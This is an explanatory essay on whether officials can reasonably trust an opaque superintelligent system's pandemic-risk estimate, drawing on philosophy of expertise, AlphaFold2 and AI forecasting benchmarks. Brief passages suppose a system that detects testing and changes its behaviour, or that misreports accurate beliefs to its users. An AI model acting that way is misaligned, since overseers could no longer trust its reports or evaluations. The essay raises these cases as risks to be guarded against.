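# Whether a superintelligent system's catastrophic-risk estimate can be trusted without seeing its calculations

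## What is being claimed, and what is hidden?

A superintelligent system is an AI system that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every intellectual task, including forecasting. No publicly known system fits that description. If one existed, governments would probably ask it about pandemics and other large dangers, and it could answer with a risk estimate, a stated probability that a specified harm will occur within a specified time, with or without a specified action. Officials might be unable to examine the calculation behind the estimate. Patients and judges face a milder form of this problem when they rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, and philosophers have written much about when such reliance is reasonable. A warning of catastrophe is a harder case because the recommended action may itself do great damage, while a long delay may make it too late to prevent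 the catastrophe.

In the travel-closure example, a fictional case with fictional numbers, a superintelligent system reports to a government that there is a 30 per cent chance that an undetected pathogen will kill 100 million people within a year. It estimates that stopping all international passenger travel for six months would reduce the chance to 3 per cent, and it recommends doing so. The government had previously estimated the chance of the same harm at 1 in 1,000. No laboratory has isolated the pathogen, and no hospital has noticed unusual deaths.

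Such a closure is a drastic intervention, meaning an action that is certain to cause great harm and is hard or impossible to reverse. Although flights can resume after six months, airlines that went bankrupt in the meantime will not return, and a patient who missed an operation abroad may have died.

### The parts of the report

The report has at least six parts, although it looks like a single claim to a minister. Any part can be wrong even if the others are right.

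| Part | In the travel-closure example | How it could fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Faint signals in sewage samples, clinic records and gene databases | A laboratory contaminated the samples |
| Causal model | How the pathogen spreads, how often it kills, how people react | Infected people turn out to be contagious for two days, not ten |
| Arithmetic | The steps from observations and model to 30 per cent | A slip in the calculation |
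| Assumed effect of the action | Stopping passenger travel lowers the chance to 3 per cent | The pathogen has already reached every large country |
| Value judgement | The lives saved matter more than what the closure destroys | The public weighs those harms differently |
| Recommendation | Stop all international passenger travel for six months | A cheaper measure would do nearly as well |

The calculation takes as given the observations, the causal assumptions, the assumed effect of the closure and the value judgement. Great reasoning power guarantees none of these premises. It is excellent evidence that the arithmetic is right and fair evidence that the causal model is good. It is weaker evidence that the observations are sound, because a contaminated sample can mislead even a brilliant analyst, and it is hardly any evidence that the system weighs bankruptcies against deaths as the public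 would. In *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), the mathematician Jun-Yong Park writes that a valid proof can still rest on false premises, pursue the wrong objective or answer a badly specified question.

Suppose that the 30 per cent is correct, in the sense that an ideal reasoner with the same evidence would arrive at the same figure. That alone does not justify closing the airports. The system's estimated probability that 100 million people will die within the year is 30 per cent without the closure and 3 per cent with it, and the case for closure depends on the difference. The lower figure is a separate claim about what would happen if governments did something they have never done. If the pathogen is already everywhere, the probability may be 30 per cent in both cases, and the closure would achieve nothing. Even if both figures are right, somebody still has to compare the closure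 with other measures, such as testing every passenger on arrival, and decide how much hardship a given reduction in risk is worth. The closure might also be the best choice available even if the 30 per cent is several times too high.

Asking only whether the 30 per cent estimate is right covers about half of what a minister needs to know. Park's questions for any consequential recommendation are a better start: what did the system optimise, what evidence did it leave out, which failures remain plausible, and did it answer the question people asked?

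### Secrecy, size and missing concepts

Opacity is the condition of a calculation that people cannot examine. It has three sources which matter here, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest kind of opacity is secrecy, where somebody who could show the calculation declines to. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Any trained reviewer could assess its statistical model, and only trade-secret protection prevents this. A legislature could remove that protection. In the travel-closure example, the system's operator might withhold patients' records for privacy, or the pathogen's genetic sequence for fear that somebody would build it. Those are respectable reasons, but the operator could still choose to disclose the material, perhaps only to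 a small cleared group.

Size is different, because readers may not understand a system even when its owner publishes everything. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people who are competent to understand a machine may be unable to do so in practice because it has too many connections and weights for anyone to go through. For example, on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it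 would fill about 60,000 pages; the figure of 250,000 repeated in the press was a joke by Alpöge. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct after several independent checking programs had accepted it, although no person had read it.

Disclosing the proof did not make it clear, but further work can make it clearer. One team soon compressed it to about 76,000 lines, according to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. That is less than 0.5% of the original length, which suggests that much of the original was padding. A risk calculation might or might not shrink in the same way. A simulation of several billion travellers, for example, is large because it models a large world.

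The third source of opacity is a lack of shared concepts. People could have the whole calculation, short enough to read, and still not know what its terms refer to. The sociologist Jenna Burrell described this in 2016 as a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and human styles of interpretation; *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls it "opacity as cognitive mismatch". Park recounts an experiment that shows how the mismatch can be overcome. Researchers trained a small neural network on modular arithmetic, addition in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock, and then analysed how it worked. The network had turned addition into rotation about a circle by using discrete Fourier transforms, which nobody had taught it. The researchers could decode it only because they already knew Fourier analysis.

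A superintelligent system's model of epidemics might depend on quantities that no epidemiologist has a name for. Publishing the model would then give the government numbers it couldn't interpret. People can learn new concepts, and there is no proof that any idea is permanently beyond them, but doing so takes years of study, and the government would have only months to respond to the pathogen. Disclosure would therefore end the secrecy and begin to address the calculation's size, but it would do little to help the minister with the missing concepts.

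It is often unclear whether an argument is hard to follow because it is long or because its ideas are unfamiliar. Either or both could be true of the Riemann proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the mathematician James Maynard's remark that no human yet fully understands it, and Alpöge has described Claude making advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

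Burrell's own list includes concealment and cognitive mismatch, but has technical illiteracy where the list above has size. Rost distinguishes six forms across six existing arrangements for governing AI, and argues that disclosure fully resolves only trade secrecy. His most troubling addition is a system that detects when it is being examined and changes its behaviour in response. Rost offers the scheme as a hypothesis, based on a small sample that he rated alone, and it needs more testing. But the warning is relevant to the travel-closure example, because a system far more capable than its examiners would be well placed to notice them.

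### Believing, acting and deciding

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. The minister's credence in the catastrophe was 0.001 before the report arrived. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10 per cent chance will happen. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so we cannot judge the 30 per cent estimate solely by whether the pathogen kills nobody or 100 million people.

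To defer is to use another's probability in place of one's own, either in forming a belief or in making a decision. A minister who defers in her beliefs raises her own estimate from 0.1 per cent to 30 per cent and sets aside whatever grounds she had for the lower figure. If she defers only in her decisions, she might follow a cabinet rule that obliges her to plan on 30 per cent while privately believing the figure is 2 per cent. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange uses the word more broadly. He treats a reliable system's output as a weighty reason to add to the user's own reasons, rather than a replacement for them. On his account, the minister would still take into account the absence of reports from hospitals.

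These terms help to separate questions that people often run together. Whether to believe the number depends on evidence about the system and the pathogen. Whether to act on it also depends on what the closure would cost, what else the government could do and how much it would lose by waiting. For example, one official might accept the 30 per cent but refuse the closure because she doubts the 3 per cent. Her colleague might settle on 2 per cent, which is still twenty times the government's earlier figure, and think that is enough reason to start testing sewage at every airport.

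Accuracy does not settle who has the authority to decide. The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced a small version of this question in *State v. Loomis*, a challenge to the use of COMPAS risk scores in sentencing. As Rost recounts, the court could not verify the secret method. It allowed judges to consult the score and required written warnings about the tool's limits, but forbade judges to let the score determine a sentence.

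Rost also distinguishes the power to halt or reverse something from the ability to justify it, which bears on the minister's case. A regulator can order a system shut down without understanding how it works, so opacity leaves that power largely intact, but it undermines justification. On the account of legitimacy that Rost adopts, a government must be able to defend its decisions with reasons accessible to the people they bind, and "the system told us" gives a stranded passenger nothing to assess. This standard can be met even when few citizens could follow the reasoning themselves. When a drug is approved, for example, independent specialists can follow the statistics and argue about them in public, and citizens can rely on that argument. No such specialists exist in the travel-closure example.

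### How near present systems are

By late 2026, AI systems have surpassed the best people at some of the hardest expert work. Park reports that in May a general-purpose model from OpenAI disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, and that nine mathematicians verified the argument the same day. The Riemann proof followed in November. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember it as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in arguably the most difficult mental endeavour. The lead is narrower in medicine, where Lange notes that AI systems read X-rays and other scans faster than doctors and, in some cases, more accurately.

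Whether this amounts to superintelligence is disputed. After the Riemann announcement, Elon Musk said that it had arrived, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that machines still cannot drive the way a seventeen-year-old learns to in twenty hours, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta and has an interest in the answer, takes a position between them. He writes that superintelligence "is arriving" but that models still lack know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation, as quoted by Raj (2026) in *Superintelligence is arriving*. If Wang is right, models still lack what the travel-closure example requires, because a warning about an undetected pathogen depends on knowing how laboratories mislabel samples and on running tests to check. The International AI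 Safety Report 2026, written before the autumn's results, found that general-purpose systems still made basic errors in multi-step projects and generated false information, according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*. None of these systems meets this report's definition of superintelligence, which requires superiority in nearly every intellectual task.

Today's large models are already opaque. Park says the tools for looking inside them yield fragments, with no theory of what the whole model has learned. Researchers did decode a network that does modular arithmetic, but it was many orders of magnitude smaller than current models. Models can also write out their reasoning, but researchers dispute how faithfully the text records what produced the answer. Nobody had to read Claude's reasoning to check the Riemann proof, because the theorem depends on nothing outside mathematics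 and a program, Lean, could test each line. An estimated 30 per cent chance of 100 million deaths depends on sewage samples and on how frightened people behave, which Lean cannot check.

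## Can it be reasonable to believe a source whose reasoning one cannot follow?

Most of what an educated person believes about medicine, engineering or physics depends on reasoning that somebody else did. In 1985, the American philosopher John Hardwig argued that if a layperson has good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for a claim, she has good reason to believe it, even if she could never follow the expert's argument. If she insisted on working everything out alone, she would usually end up with worse beliefs.

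Experts also rely on each other for claims they cannot check. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, notes that some scientific papers have thousands of authors, and that one author typically cannot repeat another's part of the work. If it were unreasonable to believe anything one could not check, those authors could not reasonably believe their own paper.

Reasonable belief, then, cannot always require following the source's reasoning. It is harder to say how a layperson should tell which sources deserve belief. According to Levy, Hardwig argued in a 1991 paper that laypeople can gain knowledge from experts but have no real grounds for accepting what experts tell them, so those who trust the right people are in effect lucky. A minister considering whether to stop all international passenger travel would want better grounds for trusting a source.

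### Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a principle of epistemic deference. He reasoned that a future superintelligence would be better placed than people to find out what is true. Its beliefs would probably, on most topics, be more likely than theirs to be correct, so people should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. The EA Forum, a website of the effective altruism movement, calls the principle a heuristic, and Bostrom's "probably", "most topics" and "whenever feasible" leave room for exceptions.

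Bostrom was discussing what values people should build into a superintelligent system, not whether to believe its warnings. People's ideas about morality, and even about their own interests, are probably full of mistakes, so he suggested that designers specify a method for finding values instead of a finished list. The system would use this method to work out what is right, or what people would want if they understood matters better. The principle of deference is his reason for leaving that work to the system.

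The principle is about what a superintelligence believes, but the minister has only what the system reports, so the principle supports believing the report only if the system is honest. Bostrom discusses designers who are still choosing what the system will pursue and can at least try to make it honest. The minister in the travel-closure example faces a system that is already running and does not know whether its designers succeeded. Bostrom warns in the same book that nobody can assume a superintelligence will share human values such as concern for others, and that it would probably have reasons to acquire resources whatever its final goals were. Such a system might have very accurate beliefs about the pathogen and still misreport them.

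The principle is also comparative, so the system could do better than the government and still be badly wrong. Suppose an ideal reasoner with the same evidence would put the chance of catastrophe at 4 per cent. The system's 30 per cent would be too high by a factor of 7.5, and the government's earlier figure of 0.1 per cent would be too low by a factor of 40.

### Reliability in place of transparency

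Scientists relied on calculations they could not follow long before modern AI. Schliesser (*In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, 2026) recalls that the philosopher Paul Humphreys connected early neural networks with Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by running a model many times with random inputs. Physicists used some of these simulations even though they could not, in practice, follow the calculations.

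In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) set out to explain why the physicists were justified. They define a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person cannot then access and survey all the steps that justify its result. Surveying the steps means checking them in a finite time. By this definition, most computer simulations are opaque to everyone. If justified belief required surveying every step, hardly anyone would be justified in believing a weather forecast.

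Their alternative, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory of the philosopher Alvin Goldman. On Goldman's theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. He compares such a process to an espresso machine. A reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, while an unreliable one makes a good cup only by luck. The drinker does not have to understand how the machine works. In the version for computers, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

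In Goldman's original theory, nobody has to know that the process is reliable. That would be of little use to the minister, because whether she was justified in believing the system would depend on whether it was reliable, which she could not tell. Durán and Formanek therefore add that a person who calls a process reliable needs reasons, and that the methods which supply those reasons must be reliable too. Their example is a well-known simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated. It begins by scattering households at random, so if the random-number generator is faulty, nobody can trust the results. The generator therefore has to be tested, and the test itself has to be checked. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

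They describe four sources of evidence for reliability, without measuring how much each contributes:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations its designers chose, and validation compares its output with measurements of the real world. Durán and Formanek consider these methods stronger than expert opinion.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers find out whether models with different assumptions give the same result, and which shared feature produces it.
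- **History.** Past successes and failures of the method count for or against it.
- **Expert knowledge.** This is weak by itself, because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

In the travel-closure example, verification might show that the system had correctly derived 30 per cent from its own assumptions. Validation would require comparing its forecasts with real outbreaks. Marco Ajelli and colleagues used a form of robustness analysis when they compared two simulations and treated agreement between them as evidence for both. But Durán and Formanek point out that robustness does not show how often a predicted event actually happens. Even if ten models predicted the same rate of spread for a contagious pathogen, the minister would still not know whether the pathogen existed.

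Julian Newman thinks this gives up on transparency too early. He regards opacity as a symptom of poor software engineering, since engineers can find and correct errors in a program made of well-designed modules. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering hides detail too, because a programmer can use a module without looking inside it. Newman's advice is also hard to apply to a neural network, whose connections come from training rather than a programmer's design.

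Durán later extended the account to medicine with the ethicist Karin Jongsma. They argue that the reliability of an opaque diagnostic program can justify a doctor in believing its output, but is not enough to justify acting on it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarizing their work, agrees with them that medical AI should not replace physicians. Likewise, a system's reliability can justify the minister in believing its risk estimate, but is not enough to justify the closure.

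### AlphaFold2 and what made it testable

Simulations begin from equations that people chose, but Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that AI raises a further difficulty. On the prevailing view, scientists who depend on work they cannot check need to trust the colleagues who did it, and they can place such trust only in agents whom others can hold accountable. If a neural network is opaque to everyone, no colleague understands all that it has learned, so scientists have nobody to trust in this way.

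Ortmann's *Of opaque oracles* (2025) uses AlphaFold2, a program from the AI company DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, as a counterexample to the view that relying on an opaque system requires trusting somebody who understands it. Ortmann argues that tests must instead have established that the system is reliable for the task in question, and that trustworthy researchers must have carried out those tests properly.

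Biologists could test AlphaFold2 because they have other ways of finding a protein's shape, such as passing X-rays through crystals of it. They had worked out more than 100,000 shapes by the time the program appeared. They also had the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which the Society for Social Studies of Science describes as a contest held every two years for research groups from all over the world. The organisers use proteins whose shapes experimenters have recently determined but not yet published, so no competitor can look up the answers. AlphaFold2 was the first program to reach a score of 90, which the contest's researchers regarded as equivalent to experimental accuracy, according to the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog critical of AI.

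The same blog cites a survey in which only 6 per cent of structural biologists said they usually or always trust AlphaFold's results, and adds that biologists now publish more experimental structures than before. This suggests that specialists still want to check particular predictions even when they can see that a program has a good general record, though it does not show that AlphaFold is unreliable. Mihai (2026), in *AI Is Changing Science*, reports a similar view from a panel of Nobel laureates, including John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold2, that trust still comes from testing.

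Philosophers disagree about whether an untested prediction from a program such as AlphaFold counts as scientific knowledge. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) sets out three claims that cannot all be true: AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge; predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless scientists can derive them from established principles; and scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. The paper accepts the first two and rejects the third, arguing that scientific knowledge need not belong to any individual.

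The travel-closure example lacks nearly everything that made AlphaFold2 testable. Nobody already knows the right answer, and there is only one suspected pathogen, whereas biologists could check AlphaFold2 against thousands of proteins. A wrong answer could also do harm, which it wouldn't in a protein contest. If the government closes the airports and the predicted deaths don't occur, it may be unable to tell whether the closure worked or the danger was imaginary.

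Even a well-tested system may not give its users knowledge when mistakes would be very serious. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (Schmidt, Putora and Fijten, 2025) argues that opacity undermines doctors' knowledge in high-stakes cases, although medical AI is often very reliable. A doctor cannot see when an opaque system has malfunctioned, so she is partly lucky if its output about a particular patient is true. The philosopher Baron holds that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis, which roughly means enough experience of the system being right. *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson, 2025) defends him against a critic. These positions are compatible. A good record can justify relying on a system over many patients, but the doctor still cannot rule out that a particular patient is an exception, and the minister has only one case to decide.

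### Expert, authority or instrument?

Some philosophers reject the comparison with human experts. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) deny that high predictive accuracy makes an AI system an expert. On the account they adopt, expertise requires understanding, as well as intellectual abilities that AI systems do not show. A person and a system together can qualify as an expert if the person has successfully made the system part of her own thinking. A radiologist who knows when to overrule her scanner's software might be an example. An AI system by itself can have only weak authority, and only in certain contexts, according to a summary by Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine.

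This argument is about contemporary machine learning, and a superintelligent system might well understand epidemics. But combining person and system would not help the minister much, because her advisers could hardly make the system part of their own competence without knowing where it was likely to go wrong.

Eloïse Boisseau's *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026; abstract on PhilPeople) attacks the argument that a layperson may trust AI systems as blindly as she trusts human experts because both are "black boxes" to her. One weakness of this analogy is that other cardiologists would notice if a cardiologist's reasoning were nonsense, while a superintelligent system has no colleagues who could check its reasoning in this way.

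Human experts do not always explain themselves either. The Prindle Institute (2023) calls it "black-box expertise" when experts state a conclusion without making their method, evidence or reasoning available. One of its examples is AI researcher Paul Christiano's remark that there is maybe a 50/50 chance of catastrophe shortly after AI systems reach human level. Still, a journalist could ask Christiano for his reasons and other researchers could assess them.

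Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that Boisseau's objections fail because the analogy is meant to prove only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that AI may be a new kind of case, both a scientific instrument and an expert. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, had already argued that new principles entitle scientists to rely on deep learning. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, would leave the classification open. Testimony usually requires an intention to communicate, which present AI systems probably lack, but Bell thinks philosophers can treat a system as if it were a human witness wherever the two are alike in the relevant respects.

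Majszak and Sartori are right about what is at stake for the minister. She needs to know whether the 30 per cent estimate is likely to be near the truth, and a system with no understanding could be accurate, as AlphaFold2 is about proteins. But the difference between the cardiologist and the system still matters. People can reasonably trust experts whose reasoning they cannot follow partly because other experts check them, and anyone who extends that trust to a superintelligent system has to say what would replace those checks.

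### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In 2001 Goldman asked how a novice could choose between experts who disagree. He thought she could do better than trust blindly, using five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts offer, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who certify experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The minister faces such a disagreement, between the system's estimate of 30 per cent and the government's estimate of 1 in 1,000.

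Goldman expected novices to observe which expert was better at rebutting the other, rather than judge the arguments directly. Levy objects that this mostly reveals skill in debate, and that a well-prepared industry spokesman will outperform a scientist who argues badly. A superintelligent system could out-argue the government's epidemiologists whether it was right or wrong, so its success in debate would be almost no evidence that it was right. Only a poor performance would be informative. If the system could not explain why hospitals had noticed no unusual deaths, the minister should take the warning less seriously.

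The French data protection authority, CNIL, points out in *Predicting without explaining* that a misleading account of a system's reasoning could lead someone to reject a correct answer. Lange adds that AI systems don't show signs that they are failing, such as the hesitation one might notice in a doctor facing a case beyond her competence.

Agreement among experts is better evidence, provided they reached their views independently. Suppose the government could ask a second superintelligent system, from another company, that would confirm a sound warning 95 times in 100 and an unsound one 5 times in 100. Its agreement would multiply the odds that the warning is sound by 95/5, or 19. But if both systems had learned from the same contaminated sewage records, the second might confirm an unsound warning 90 times in 100, and its agreement would multiply the odds by only 95/90, or about 1.06. Agreement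 from a hundred copies of the original system would likewise barely change the odds.

Levy doubts that outsiders can judge how independent even human scientists are of one another. Scientists constantly rely on each other for good reasons, and it takes knowledge of the field to tell when they do so too much. To judge the independence of AI systems, the minister would need to know what data they share and how similar different companies' methods are. The systems' owners could tell her some of this without explaining the calculation.

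Novices also rely on the institutions that appraise experts. A patient who cannot judge a surgeon can find out whether a medical board has licensed him, and the board's examiners know enough to mark his answers. But no examiner knows more about epidemics than a superintelligent system. Testers could still set questions whose answers they hold back and then vouch for the score, as the organisers of the protein contest do, but they could not vouch for answers to questions that nobody else can answer. They would also have to allow for the possibility, which Rost raised, that a system behaves differently when it detects a test.

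The minister should find out whether the company that operates the system has a financial interest in its estimate, as it may if it sells disease surveillance. She would also want to know what the system learned to pursue in training. If its trainers penalised missed disasters far more heavily than false alarms, it might exaggerate risks without intending to deceive. Its motives would be harder to guess than a human adviser's, because people have long experience of other people but none of superintelligent systems, whose goals might be unlike any person's.

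That leaves the track record, which requires the least understanding of how the expert thinks. *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* (Douven and Kriegeskorte, 2025) uses a computer model, supplied with a large set of probability judgements made by real people, to show how a community could learn whom to believe without being told who the experts are. Each simulated agent gradually gave more weight to peers who outperformed it, and the community came to defer to the better judges. This happened faster when agents shared reputations. The model works because agents find out how well their peers have done. A superintelligent system could build such a record on ordinary outbreaks, but it would have far fewer chances to do so on events that kill 100 million people.

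Levy concludes that Goldman's criteria cannot create trust. People use them to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones, and people who start by trusting the wrong sources will extend that trust just as readily. The minister would be extending trust in this way if she believed the system because a national laboratory she trusts had vouched for its testers. Her belief would be as good as the weakest link between the laboratory and the 30 per cent estimate, much as in Durán and Formanek's chain of reliable processes.

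It can be reasonable to believe a source whose reasoning nobody can follow if trustworthy people have shown that the source is reliable on questions of the same kind. AlphaFold2 met that condition for protein shapes, so it was reasonable to rely on it despite its opacity. A superintelligent system might meet it for forecasts of next month's influenza cases. It is much less clear that anyone could show the system's estimates of catastrophes to be reliable, since such events are rare and the governments that receive the warnings will try to prevent them.

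## What can past forecasts show about a rare catastrophe?

A government could start recording a superintelligent system's forecasts years before the system warned of any pandemic. Each month the system might forecast influenza cases, election results and grain prices, and officials could compare its probabilities with what happened. But catastrophes are so rare that even a long record would give the minister little evidence for judging the 30 per cent estimate in the travel-closure example.

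### How forecasts are scored

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that influenza cases will rise next month. If they rise, she scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If they don't, she scores (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64. Her overall score is the average over all her questions, and lower is better. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that answering 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25. The Brier score is "strictly proper", which means that a forecaster can expect her best score only by stating the probability she believes.

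A forecaster can get a low score, which is a good one, without much skill. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests AI models on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, therefore compares each model's score with the score from using only the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen. This comparison matters most when events are rare. If something happens 1 per cent of the time, a person who always answers 1 per cent will average about 0.0099, which looks very good even though she cannot tell a dangerous week from a safe one.

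She would also be perfectly calibrated, because events she gives a 1 per cent chance happen 1 per cent of the time.

### AI forecasters against the best people

During 2026, AI forecasters roughly drew level with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI programs ("bots") and a team of ten professional human forecasters ("Pros") answer some of the same questions. In spring 2026 the two sides shared 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten best bots and compared the result with the Pros' combined forecast. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores since 2024:

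| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the spring result runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side might be better. The best individuals are still human, since four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer tournament. But on 5 September an AI won for the first time in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a separate contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

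ForecastBench, another test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have been exceptionally accurate over many questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, published the results in July in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41). It ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and these questions often concern one-off events. The institute warned that its human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

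The comparison has other problems. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that the human score comes from 39 superforecasters who forecast once, on 21 July 2024. By August 2026 only 57 of their market questions had resolved, along with 521 questions generated from statistical databases. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but both objections are fair.

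For the minister, a more serious problem is that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price, which is already a forecast. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price, and that none demonstrably beat it after he corrected for the number of tests. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9 on the benchmark's index. The two entries that came closest to demonstrably beating it were Cassi's system, with 76.6, and the superforecasters, with 75.6. ForecastBench's own simple models scored 68.1 with the price but only 51.5 without it, and answering 50 per cent to every question scores 50. A system that warned of a pathogen nobody else had noticed would have no market price to start from.

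### The arithmetic of rare events

The false-alarm rate is the probability that a system issues a warning when there is no real threat. When real threats are rare, even a low rate can produce more false warnings than there are real threats. Suppose the system reviews the world's disease data regularly and a real threat is present at one review in 1,000. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would issue about ten false warnings for every real threat.

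Suppose the system has made *n* reviews when there was no threat and has never issued a warning. If its false-alarm rate is *f* and the reviews are independent, the probability of this record is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *f* is the rate that makes this probability 5 per cent. Solving (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred reviews without a false alarm therefore support only the claim that the rate is below about 3 per cent. Supporting a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such reviews, or almost 58 years at one a week.

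Daily reviews would reach 3,000 in just over eight years, but they would not be independent, because today's sewage data are much like yesterday's. If a laboratory began contaminating its samples, the system might raise a false alarm every day for a month, and the previous eight years without alarms would have given no hint of the problem. Forecasters' errors can be correlated too. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in summer 2026, forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems, within the year. It also reports the view that forecasters' repeated underestimates of AI since 2022 may be a single large error, because AI capabilities tend to improve together. If so, counting the underestimates as independent trials would overstate the evidence they provide.

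Checking whether small probabilities are calibrated is just as hard. Over 300 forecasts of rare events, we would expect 3 occurrences if the true rate were 1 per cent and 9 if it were 3 per cent. Seeing 6 would be only 1.8 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower. If the events were as rare as the government thought the pandemic was, or ten times rarer, 300 forecasts would probably include no occurrences.

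Exaggerating a very small risk barely worsens a forecaster's Brier score. Suppose that the true chance of some disaster is 0.1 per cent and the system always answers 3 per cent. Its expected score worsens by (0.03 − 0.001)², or about 0.0008. The superforecasters' advantage over the market on ForecastBench was 0.0173, about twenty times as much. A single 30 per cent forecast of a disaster that did not happen would add only 0.00009 to the average score over 1,000 forecasts. A system could therefore top a forecasting leaderboard while greatly overstating the risk of catastrophe.

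Testing the system on past pandemics would not solve the problem, because the system would have read about them. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's own studies, treats claims of superhuman accuracy as doubtful when they rest on events that had already happened, and cites evidence that models cannot convincingly pretend not to know an outcome. Developers could run a better test by training a system only on material from before 2019 and asking it about 2020, but this would add only one pandemic to the record.

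### Why a warning is unlike a tournament question

Catastrophes are also unlike the questions that forecasters usually answer. Dominus notes that on half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0 or 100, so traders were already nearly certain of the answer. In *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, Goodwin and Wright point out that collections of past cases are likely to leave out very rare events with massive effects. They cite the Black Monday stock-market crash, a fall of 20 standard deviations. Under the normal distribution that financial models often assume, such a fall should happen once in several billion lifetimes of the universe. A model may fit thousands of ordinary trading days and still be badly wrong about a crash. Lange says users should withhold or reconsider their deference when a claim lies outside the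 domain in which a system has been validated. A warning of an undetected pathogen would probably lie outside that domain.

Past forecasts are even weaker evidence for the estimate that a closure would reduce the risk to 3 per cent, because that estimate is conditional on a particular action. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten reports that experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the top superforecasters on such questions. The institute is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Unlike governments considering a travel closure, researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

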